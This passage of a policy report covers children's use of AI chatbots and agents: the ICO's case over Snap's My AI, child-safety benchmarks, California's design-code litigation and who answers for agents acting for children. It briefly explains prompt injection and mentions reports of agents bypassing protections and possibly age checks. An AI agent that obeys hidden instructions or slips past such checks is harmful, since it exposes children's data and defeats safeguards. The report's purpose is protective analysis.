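| Data limits | Limits on retention, training and use for adverts | Explain data use when a child starts to confide; allow inferences only for the reply | Stopping children from volunteering secrets |
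| Nudge rules | Bans on streaks and late-night notifications | Extend them to pleas not to leave, claimed jealousy and claims to be human | Separating flattery from deserved praise by a fixed rule |
| Breaks and time limits | Night-time limits, probably | Add an exception for emergencies and consider total daily use | Preventing dependence that builds up over many short chats |
| Parental controls | Linked accounts and quiet hours, for families who use them | Limit alerts to serious danger and let teenagers choose another trusted adult | Protecting children whose parents are absent, unaware or the cause of the distress |

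## Do risk assessments and product tests work, and can the law require them for AI?

There is little evidence that risk assessments make children safer. In the clearest case involving generative AI, Snap changed its assessment far more than it changed its chatbot. Product tests are more informative because they show what a chatbot writes to a child, but their results go out of date quickly. American courts have blocked California from requiring companies to assess whether children might see harmful content, and it is unsettled how far the courts' reasoning applies to AI.

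### What a risk assessment contains

Under British law, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must cover:

- what the company will do with the data, and why;
- whether that use is necessary and proportionate;
- the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- what the company will do about those risks.

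The ICO recommends rating each risk by its likelihood and severity, then rating it again with the company's safeguards in place. For example, Snap considered the risk that its chatbot would show teenagers unsuitable content or adverts. It rated the harm as probable and significant, which made the overall risk high, but thought its safeguards reduced the risk to medium. If a risk remains high, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.

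These ratings are the company's own judgements. The High Court has held that a company must use reasonable judgement, based on reasonable enquiry. It also held that an assessment fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking, which makes a careless assessment easier to reject than an optimistic one.

An assessment is useful if it identifies the risks that children later face and leads the company to reduce them. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does either, because companies don't have to publish their assessments. There seems to be no study comparing outcomes for children on products with good and bad assessments. Some large companies have not done an assessment at all, including Reddit until 2025.

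### What happened with Snapchat's My AI

Snap released Snapchat's chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. The subscriber trial exposed an unusually young group to an untested product. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35% of the chatbot's daily UK users during the trial, but only about 14.5% of Snapchat's UK users a year later.

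Snap at first declined to show the ICO its risk assessment, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO then used its legal powers to obtain four versions, and in October 2023 it provisionally found that none met the legal standard. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) described "a worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users before launch.

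Snap produced a fifth version 47 days later. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares it with the first four.

| Subject | First four versions | Fifth version | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How My AI uses data | Gave little detail on advertising or how long Snap keeps data | Explains step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplies adverts, do with data | None recorded |
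| Risks to teenagers | Rated high, without reasons | Analyses them under each of the Children's Code's 15 standards | None by itself |
| Safeguards for teenagers | None specific to them in the first two | Lists age-appropriate replies, information for parents and limits on homework help | Parents could switch My AI off by February 2024 |
| Warning against sharing sensitive information | The first three cited a warning that Snap later moved to a support page | Matches the notice users see | Snap revised the notice in December 2023 |

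In the fifth version, Snap also acknowledges that teenagers might tell My AI too much or depend on it for emotional support, which could leave them isolated or lonely. In the earlier versions, Snap did not explain how it had reached its ratings for teenagers.

The ICO proposed ordering Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised risk assessment was adequate. The fifth version of the assessment met the legal requirements, so the ICO had no grounds for the order and closed the case in May 2024.

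### Did the chatbot change, or only the paperwork?

Most of the changes were to the paperwork. The revised notice and the new switch for parents did change the product, but neither altered what My AI wrote to teenagers who kept using it. One safeguard listed in the fifth version might have done so: Snap tells OpenAI when a user is under 18 so that My AI can reply appropriately. But Snap had already told the ICO in July 2023 that it passed on whether a user's stated age was 13 to 17. By November it was using the lower of the stated age and an age estimated by its own systems. This may have identified more teenagers, but it isn't clear when Snap made the change.

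The ICO didn't decide whether Snap's conclusions were right. For instance, Snap argued that people would probably be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with My AI than with an ordinary search service. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but didn't endorse its answer. It also made no finding on whether Snap kept data for too long, had a valid legal basis for using it or complied with data protection law more generally.

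The case also exposed a weakness in the duty to consult the regulator. All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said it had meant to write "medium" and had copied the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted the explanation, which a senior executive had supported in a signed statement. Even if the mistake was honest, the rule gives companies a reason to choose "medium", because a "high" rating would delay the launch.

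The ICO got Snap, a large company, to consider risks it had barely analysed, and the threat of an order clearly worked better than an informal request. But My AI had been available for almost nine months before Snap produced an adequate assessment. In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) told the industry to consider the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

### Why one assessment isn't enough for a chatbot

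A company can assess a private-account setting once and rely on the result until someone changes the setting. A chatbot's replies vary and may get worse during a long conversation, and an update can change them overnight. Snap added voice messages to My AI between the fourth and fifth assessments, which were only six months apart. A company like Snap also depends on a supplier that can update the underlying model.

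Rare failures also add up. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 500, a child who receives 100 replies in a week has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one, assuming each reply carries the same risk. A tester who sends 300 messages and finds no mistakes can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is five times the rate in this example.

A company can still use an assessment to settle some questions before launch, such as how long to keep conversations and whether to use them for adverts. For the AI's replies, the assessment should set out which tests the company will run, what failure rate it will tolerate and which updates require new tests. A regulator could then ask for the test results instead of judging how well the assessment is written.

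### Benchmarks for children's use of AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers built several on child safety in 2025. MinorBench tests whether models refuse 299 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and drugs under different instructions. Safe-Child-LLM uses 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. SproutBench has 1,283 prompts covering ages from early childhood to 18. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the published scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the prompts are still useful.

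Refusal is a poor measure of whether an answer is good for a child. A 10-year-old who asks what suicide means needs a careful explanation and perhaps help from an adult, and a refusal may make them stop asking. Two benchmarks from 2026 score answers on more than refusal.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KID-Bench, a benchmark for AI answers to children aged 7 to 11. It covers ten categories of question, with both single questions and longer chats in which an AI model plays the child. Another model scores each answer from 1 to 5, using criteria based on developmental psychology.

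The researchers asked models questions with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was asking, or with the age stated. Hints raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Models can therefore adapt to a child, but they do so better when given the user's age. It is important for companies to pass the age on the account to the model, especially because the audit of five popular chatbots found that they often miss hints.

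Quality fell by as much as 0.959 points in the longer chats, enough to turn a good answer scoring 4 into a middling one scoring about 3. The models' safety also varied between languages and countries, so a chatbot that passes in English may be less safe for a child who uses another language at home.

*CAREBench* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to vulnerable children and to adults trying to use them to harm a child. It focuses on early signs of danger, before anyone has asked for anything explicitly forbidden. An acceptable answer must recognise the risk and then refuse, calm the situation or redirect the user. The score is the share of answers judged unacceptable. All the leading models tested had significant gaps.

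Both benchmarks have limits. An AI playing a 9-year-old may not write like one, and an AI judge may miss a reply that would frighten a real child. *CAREBench* covers only text, so it can't test a talking toy's voice or an image generator. Its code is public, so outsiders can repeat the test, but companies can also train their models to pass it. A regulator could reduce that problem by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

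### Testing the product a child would use

Benchmarks usually test the model, but children use a product that adds instructions, filters, memory and an age setting. A safe model can become an unsafe product if the company tells it to play a flirtatious character, and filters can make a product safer than its underlying model. To find out how safe the product is for children, a tester has to open an account with a child's age and use it.

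In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI. Adults spent 50 hours talking to its characters through accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions. The testers chose the characters and steered the conversations, so the total doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would get such replies. The findings are also out of date, because Character.AI has since ended open-ended chats for minors. But the test showed that the company's protections for child accounts let harmful replies through.

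Live tests can also find failures that a model benchmark would miss. ChatGPT correctly gave the age of Common Sense Media's pretend 13-year-olds, which a benchmark might have scored as a success, but their accounts kept an adult's settings.

Live tests are slow and usually involve few accounts, so companies could run benchmarks after every major update while independent testers periodically check the product through accounts of different ages, including in long conversations spread over several days. Companies should also count complaints and emergencies, because children will do things that no tester thought of.

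### Approval and certification

5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in 2025, sets out a process for developers to identify, evaluate and reduce known risks to children, and to prepare for unknown ones, throughout an AI system's life. An ongoing process suits chatbots better than a single assessment before launch. But developers can follow it carefully and still produce a bad chatbot, so the code also needs tests of the chatbot itself.

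Stricter proposals would require an independent body to certify a product, or a regulator to approve it, before children could use it. The ICO's proposed order against Snap would have come close, although the ICO would have approved only Snap's account of the risks. To approve a chatbot itself, a regulator would have to test it, set a pass mark and decide which updates needed another test.

Existing certification schemes for children's products have a discouraging record. COPPA certification made no visible difference to the apps that Reyes and colleagues tested, and Krahl and colleagues found deceptive design in games with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. The reviewers may have done their job properly, but a parent could easily take the badge to mean more than it does.

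Certifying chatbots would have the same problems, and frequent updates would make them worse. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient. A company might also improve its chatbot's replies to the certifier's prompts without making other replies safer. To be useful, a certificate should name the version tested and the ages it covers, publish the failure rates and expire after a major update. The regulator should choose the tester, even if the company pays.

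Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. OpenAI can afford repeated testing, but a two-person firm making a reading tutor may not be able to. Evidence from children's games suggests that small developers respond to lost income by producing less. The model's supplier could do the general tests once and share the results, so that the small firm only has to test what it has added. Regulators could also reserve the most expensive checks for products that offer companionship, store children's secrets or reach very large numbers of children.

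### Why courts blocked California's assessment duty

California's design code required something similar to a British impact assessment, but courts blocked that duty before it took effect. NetChoice sued in December 2022, and a district judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the assessment duty. Its reasoning had five steps:

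1. Companies had to assess eight possible sources of harm. One was whether a product's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. They then had to plan how to reduce the risks before children used the product.
2. A company can't assess exposure to harmful content without deciding what is harmful. The state gave the example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company would have to judge which of that material was bad for children.
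3. Requiring a company to write down that opinion compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts even if only the government reads the report. Requiring it to reduce the risk also makes the company censor lawful material on the state's behalf.
4. The duty therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The state had to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.
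5. California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching families to use them and enforcing existing criminal laws.

The court also worried that the duty might require companies to treat mental health forums, news about school shootings or a teenager's post about a death in the family as potentially harmful. Every company covered by the law had to consider such content, so the court could block the duty entirely instead of waiting for a dispute over a particular website.

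The fifth step fits poorly with the evidence that optional tools probably protect fewer children than defaults. But California would have had to prove in court that voluntary filters were not enough, and show that its approach would restrict less speech than the judges feared.

The ruling did not reject every risk assessment requirement. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) noted that 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws at the time required assessments for some high-risk uses of data. The Ninth Circuit thought fears for these laws were misguided. It contrasted California's duty with a rule that makes companies report facts, such as how many people have asked them to delete their data. Requiring companies to measure certain other risks might also be lawful.

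### What happened to the rest of California's law

The 2024 ruling sent most of the law back to the district judge, who blocked all of it again in March 2025. A year later, the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that decision.

| Part of the law | Status since the March 2026 ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks, including from harmful content | Blocked | Compels companies to give opinions and censor speech |
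| 90 days to correct a violation without a penalty | Blocked | The wording is tied to the assessment duty |
| Scope test | No longer blocked | NetChoice hadn't shown how it would affect the full range of services covered |
| Age estimation | No longer blocked | Companies can protect everyone instead, and the law doesn't clearly restrict content |
| Four limits on using children's data, including profiling | Blocked | Terms such as "best interests" are too vague |
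| Ban on dark patterns (manipulative design) | Blocked | Also too vague about what harms a child |

NetChoice lost on the scope test because it had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. It had to show how the law would affect every type of service the law might cover, such as ride-hailing or payment apps, but it concentrated on services that publish content. A social media company could instead challenge the law's effect on its own service, which would be easier to prove but would protect fewer companies.

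The vagueness problem is easier for legislators to fix. The court asked whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would count as "materially detrimental" to a child. It also rejected a comparison with family courts, where a judge can decide what is in one child's best interests after hearing about that child's life. A company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its product.

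NetChoice called the ruling "a major victory", and five of the six individual provisions at issue in the appeal remain blocked. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, EPIC stressed that parts of the law could finally take effect. It argued that California could remove the vague words and keep the limits, since "best interests" appears only in the exceptions. The exception to the requirement for private defaults uses the same phrase, so California would be wise to rewrite that too.

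NetChoice's success also has a drawback for companies, because they no longer have 90 days to correct a violation. The courts have not yet decided whether the rest of the law can survive without that grace period. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the case has returned to the district court. Holland & Knight (2026) warned in March that California might again agree not to enforce the law if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

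### The suits over other codes

Holland & Knight also warned that the vague terms appear in other states' codes, which could lead to new legal challenges. Maryland's list of harms may make its "best interests" duty clearer than California's. EPIC says Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoided the terms the court rejected.

NetChoice still sued Vermont on 24 November 2026, the same day it challenged a New York law on addictive feeds and night-time notifications, according to EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*. NetChoice complains, among other things, that Vermont requires "proportionate" age assurance without clearly defining it or protecting companies that choose one method over another, Sugue reports. Another trade association, CCIA (2026), has asked Vermont's attorney general to give businesses more time to comply with the revised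 rules.

EPIC, which supports both laws, argues that NetChoice is treating rules on data and design as limits on content, and that other courts have rejected the same arguments. EPIC may be too confident about Vermont's duty of care, which depends on how design and data use affect minors. The more the duty requires a company to judge the effects of what children read, the more it resembles the one that failed in California. The California rulings don't bind a judge in Vermont, though, because Vermont is in a different federal circuit.

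Courts have been more receptive to some other child safety laws. In October 2026 another appeals court rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit upheld California's law on addictive feeds in September 2025. She sees the court's decisions as a guide for legislators, but she has a stake in this reading because she filed a brief for Common Sense Media supporting California's code.

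### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The California case concerned material that people post or publish. A chatbot writes its own replies, and American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects them.

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims continue. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

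There are reasonable arguments for and against treating a chatbot's replies as protected speech. The replies consist of words, people use them to learn and exchange ideas, and the company's training choices shape them. The Supreme Court has also protected video games, whose characters respond to the player. On the other hand, the company's staff don't choose individual replies and may not even know about them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes a protected choice when it leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful, but the Court didn't answer her question.

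Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech matters most for rules about what it may write. If they are protected, a law against a chatbot expressing affection to a child restricts speech because of its content and would probably face strict scrutiny. If they aren't, a legislature could treat a manipulative reply more like a faulty part in a toy. The first risk in Snap's fifth assessment was that My AI might give "biased, inappropriate, potentially harmful or misleading responses". British law can require Snap to analyse that risk, but an American state that required the same analysis would invite the objection that defeated California's assessment duty.

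### Which duties look safest

| Duty for a child's chatbot | Why it might survive in the US | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off memory, training on chats and use of chats for adverts by default | It limits data use, whatever the conversation is about | Vague exceptions such as "best interests" |
| Estimate age or give everyone a child's protections | The appeals court has unblocked California's version | A fuller record might show that it restricts speech |
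| Report facts, such as complaints and the number of child users | It doesn't require an opinion about harmful content | Definitions that call for a subjective judgement |
| Turn off streaks and late-night notifications | It names specific features | A company may argue that notifications are speech |
| Publish scores on a child-safety benchmark | The company reports a measurement | The scoring may contain the state's opinion of harmful content |
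| Avoid flattery or claims of affection | Courts may decide that chatbot output isn't protected | It targets the words themselves |
| Assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful replies | The replies come from the company's own product | It closely resembles the duty blocked in California |

Rules on data look most likely to survive a constitutional challenge. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions of California Age-Appropriate*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the 2024 decision because it blocked the duties based on content while recognising that privacy rules not based on content are often constitutional. The protections most likely to survive are therefore mostly ones that the Children's Code already provides, and they do little to stop a chatbot from giving a bad reply.

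Benchmark scores are harder to classify. A law could require a company to run a named test and publish the result, which looks like reporting a fact. But *CAREBench* counts some answers as unacceptable because of what they tell a child. If a state required companies to improve their scores on that test, a court might see the required score as the state's view of what children should read. A requirement only to publish the score would be easier to defend.

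A state could also do the testing itself. Its officials could open accounts as 13-year-olds and publish the replies they received, without requiring any company to write an opinion or remove anything. Parents and schools could use the results to choose a product, and a company with poor results would have a commercial reason to improve.

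## What happens to these protections when an AI agent acts for a child?

When an AI agent signs up, buys or sends messages for a child, protective default settings can still work if the service treats the account as a child's. Notices and warnings mostly stop working, because the child may never see them. British regulators say companies remain responsible for what their agents do, but it isn't yet clear which company is responsible for each step.

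Ofcom's figures on children's use of chatbots don't show how many children have let a chatbot act for them. The conclusions below are inferred from how agents and the rules work, not from measurements of children using agents.

### A 13-year-old joins a game

Suppose Owen, a 13-year-old in Britain, tells an agent to join the game his friends play and buy him an £8 costume for his character. The agent finds the website, fills in the form, accepts the terms, confirms an email address and pays. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four British regulators, calls this the "bundling" of actions. An agent can collect personal data, accept terms, pay and share data almost at once, and the user may not experience these as separate decisions.

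| Step | Who knows Owen is 13? | Who sees the notices? | Who agrees? | Which default applies? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen gives the instruction | The agent's provider, if the account is his and lists his real age | Owen, if he opened the account | Owen, to a task he described in one sentence | The provider's settings for teenagers | The provider |
| The agent signs up | The game company, if the agent gives his age | The agent | The agent, on Owen's behalf | A child's settings, if the company has his age or protects everyone | The company for its age check; probably the provider if the agent gives a wrong age |
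| The agent buys the costume | Perhaps nobody, since the card is an adult's | The agent, unless it stops to show the price | The cardholder, if the agent asks | Approval before payment, if the provider requires it | Unclear |
| A stranger messages Owen | The game company, if it got his age right at sign-up | The agent, if it handles his messages | Nobody, unless the agent asks before replying | A block on strangers' messages | The company for the block; probably the provider for the agent's reply |

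### A wrong age without a lie

An agent can put an adult's age on a child's account without anyone lying. If Owen signs up for a service through his mother's agent account, the agent may fill in the form with the birthdate it has stored, which is hers. Owen would immediately get an adult's settings.

The providers' age limits can add to the problem. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, so if Claude is acting for Owen, it is probably using an account that lists an adult's age. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, so an agent running from Owen's own account could at least start with his correct age. A strict minimum age keeps some children from using agents, but those who use them anyway may appear to be adults on every site the agent visits.

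A document or face check doesn't solve this if it verified the mother's age. The agent has to ask who the new account is for, and it should never enter a birthdate the user hasn't confirmed for that person.

Agents may also try to get past an age check. In October 2026 the ICO said it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems (DIGIT, *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers*, 2026). An agent told to join a game could similarly try to bypass its age check. Providers should make their agents stop at such checks and let the person concerned complete them.

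The game company can protect Owen without trusting the agent. If it gives every account a child's protections until it has reliable proof of age, as the Children's Code allows, Owen gets those protections even if the birthdate on the form is wrong.

### Screens the child never sees

Even a privacy notice written for children does little for Owen if only his agent reads it. This matters most when the game company relies on consent, which British law requires to be specific and informed. Owen asked for a dragon costume, so it would be hard to argue that he had also given informed consent to personalised adverts.

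If Owen were 12, the company would need a parent's consent, which an agent can't give on a child's instructions. Some methods of checking parental consent treat control of a card or email account as a sign that an adult is present. That sign is weaker once a family has given an agent access to both.

Missing the warnings may not matter much for Owen, because they made no clear difference in Ofcom's experiment with default settings. A private account protects him even if he hasn't read about it.

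A price screen is harder to replace, because it gives Owen a moment to change his mind. The DRCF suggests that an agent might need permission before it provides payment details. It also warns of "consent fatigue", where people who get too many requests start approving them automatically. A child's agent should therefore interrupt only for a few important actions, such as opening an account, spending money, sharing a photo or location, or writing to someone new. For everything else, it can keep the most protective setting. Any quiet hours should apply to the agent's requests as well as the chat, so that it doesn't wake him at 1am to approve a purchase.

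Agents could shield children from some manipulative screens. An agent filling in a form won't feel sorry for a sad cartoon pet, though Owen will still see the pet when he plays. But the DRCF notes that websites may be designed to appeal to agents instead. The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, which explores possible futures and isn't guidance, includes one in which a shopper's agent negotiates with a retailer's sales agent and exchanges personal data with it. Limits on nudge techniques would then need to cover attempts to persuade the child's agent as well as the child.

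### How much should the agent be able to see?

To confirm Owen's new account, the agent has to open one email. The easiest way to allow this is to give it access to his whole inbox, including messages from his school and his doctor. But data protection law allows a company to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and the DRCF recommends limiting an agent's access to what its task requires.

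In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. It also expected personal assistants to collect a lot of information in one place. A child's assistant could hold information about schoolwork, friendships, health worries and purchases that would otherwise be spread across separate apps.

Wide access also gives strangers a new way to reach a child's data. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system may follow them. Owen might know not to tell a stranger which school he attends, but an agent reading his messages could reveal it. The game's block on strangers' messages would reduce this risk if the company knows he is a child.

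A narrower permission would let the agent read one confirmation email from the game and then expire. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes layered protections, in which the supplier builds in the basic ones, the organisation using the agent adds its own, and individual users control what they share. For children, the supplier's layer matters most, because few 13-year-olds will review an agent's permissions. The ICO also suggests agents that keep personal information on the user's device. Owen's phone could store his birthdate and send the game only his age range, 13 to 15.

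### What an agent could do better than a child

A well-designed agent could extend protective defaults to websites that don't offer them by declining optional data collection and choosing the most private setting every time. Few children would do this for themselves, and many misunderstand what such settings do. Adults aren't much more careful. In a survey for the ICO, two in five said they never read cookie policies or settings. The ICO would like to see agents that read these policies and compare them with the user's preferences.

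However, an agent can only choose from the settings a website provides. If the game has no way to block strangers, the agent can warn Owen or refuse to join, but it can't add one.

The provider's interests may also conflict with the child's. The DRCF warns that undisclosed partnerships or advertising could influence what an agent recommends. A provider that earns commission on the dragon costume has a reason to make the purchase easier to approve than to refuse. A design code could prohibit commission on children's purchases, and compliance would be easier to check than the fairness of each recommendation.

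The agent could also keep a log of the accounts it opened, the ages it gave, the data it shared and the money it spent. Owen could use the log to find old accounts and ask companies to delete his data. But a complete log would be a detailed record of his private life. A reasonable default would show a parent the purchases and new accounts, but not Owen's messages and searches.

### Passing on a child's age

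The game company could protect Owen more reliably if the agent sent a standard signal that it was acting for a child. Some companies and other groups that responded to the DRCF's call for views supported "Know Your Agent" systems, which would let a website verify an agent's identity, intended actions and permissions. Agents already have technical standards for connecting to tools and to each other, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.

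An age signal could build on such systems. For Owen, it might state that:

- the user is between 13 and 15;
- the provider established this from a parent's confirmation;
- the agent may open an account but may not spend money without approval.

The website wouldn't need his name or exact birthdate. The second item would help it judge how far to trust the first.

A shared signal also spreads mistakes. If the provider mistook Owen for an adult, every website that relied on its signal would give him adult settings, whereas separate checks might catch the mistake on some of them. Websites should therefore add protections when they receive a "child" signal, but shouldn't unlock risky features based on an "adult" signal alone. The signal is also sensitive, because it reveals to every website that receives it that the user is a child. The agent should send it only where it affects what the child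 gets, and the law should forbid websites from using it for advertising.

COPPA would give some American websites a reason to refuse the signal. A general-audience site that detects only an agent can say it has no "actual knowledge" that the user is under 13, but a message stating the user's age would make that claim hard to defend. Legislators could remove this incentive by treating a site as knowing the age stated in any standard signal sent to it, even if the site doesn't read it.

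### What regulators have said about responsibility

British regulators have consistently said that existing law applies to agents. When the ICO opened a call for evidence on 8 October 2026, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance", DIGIT reported. This position rules out the defence that the software acted by itself, but it doesn't establish whether the agent's provider or the game company is responsible for Owen's wrong birthdate.

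Data protection law normally divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The game company is clearly the controller of the account data it keeps. The provider's role is less clear when its agent chooses, during the task, which of Owen's details to send. The ICO's January report listed this division of roles among the new risks of agents.

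The ICO's call for evidence covers the same problem. It contains 30 requests under six themes (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO asks what developers should tell the companies that use their agents about these roles, and it asks about summaries after each task and logs that would reveal tampering. None of the six themes is specifically about children, though such logs could show what age an agent gave and who approved a purchase. The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

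The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, reaches a similar conclusion about advertising. It finds that agents create no new data protection requirements for online adverts, and that a company keeps its responsibility when an agent runs its campaign. Two of its other points would also suit children's accounts. Automation should help pass on people's consent choices, including when they withdraw consent, so an agent that signs Owen up should also be able to help him leave. Companies also need evidence of what their suppliers do, and shouldn't rely only on labels or contracts.

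The Online Safety Act may cover some of an agent's work. According to the DRCF, an agent that compares prices on several sites could count as a search service, depending on the facts. If Owen's agent did this, the Act might apply to that search but not to the form the agent filled in afterwards.

### Dividing the duties

The provider is the only company that can see the whole task, while the game company controls the account Owen will use for months afterwards. Dividing responsibility between them on that basis would be workable.

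| Duty | Agent's provider | Game company |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Ask who the account is for, and pass on an age band | Give every account a child's protections until it has reliable proof of age |
| Privacy information | Show the child a short summary and anything unusual | Publish a notice that both children and agents can read |
| Defaults | Choose the most private option, and don't loosen it unless asked | Make accounts private, whoever fills in the form |
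| Spending | Get approval from the person who is paying | Limit spending on children's accounts |
| Records | Log accounts, data shared and purchases | Record the age that the agent gave |

Some of these duties overlap, so one company's mistake wouldn't leave Owen without protection. If the provider sent the wrong age, he would still get a private account. If the game had no spending limit, the agent would still ask before paying.

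Responsibility for the £8 is harder to assign. English law generally doesn't hold children to contracts for things they don't need, but the money came from his mother's card. If the agent had bought an £80 costume by mistake, she might have a claim against the agent's provider. The DRCF says consumer law's standards of quality and fitness for purpose can apply to agents, depending on the contract.

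The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer protection regulator, has also published guidance on agents, but it is for businesses that use them to deal with customers. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* reports that a business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. These consequences would apply more clearly if the game's own sales agent misled Owen than if his agent misunderstood him.

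Families could avoid most of these disputes if providers had to refund any purchase without a logged approval from the cardholder. This would put the cost on the company best able to make the agent ask for approval.
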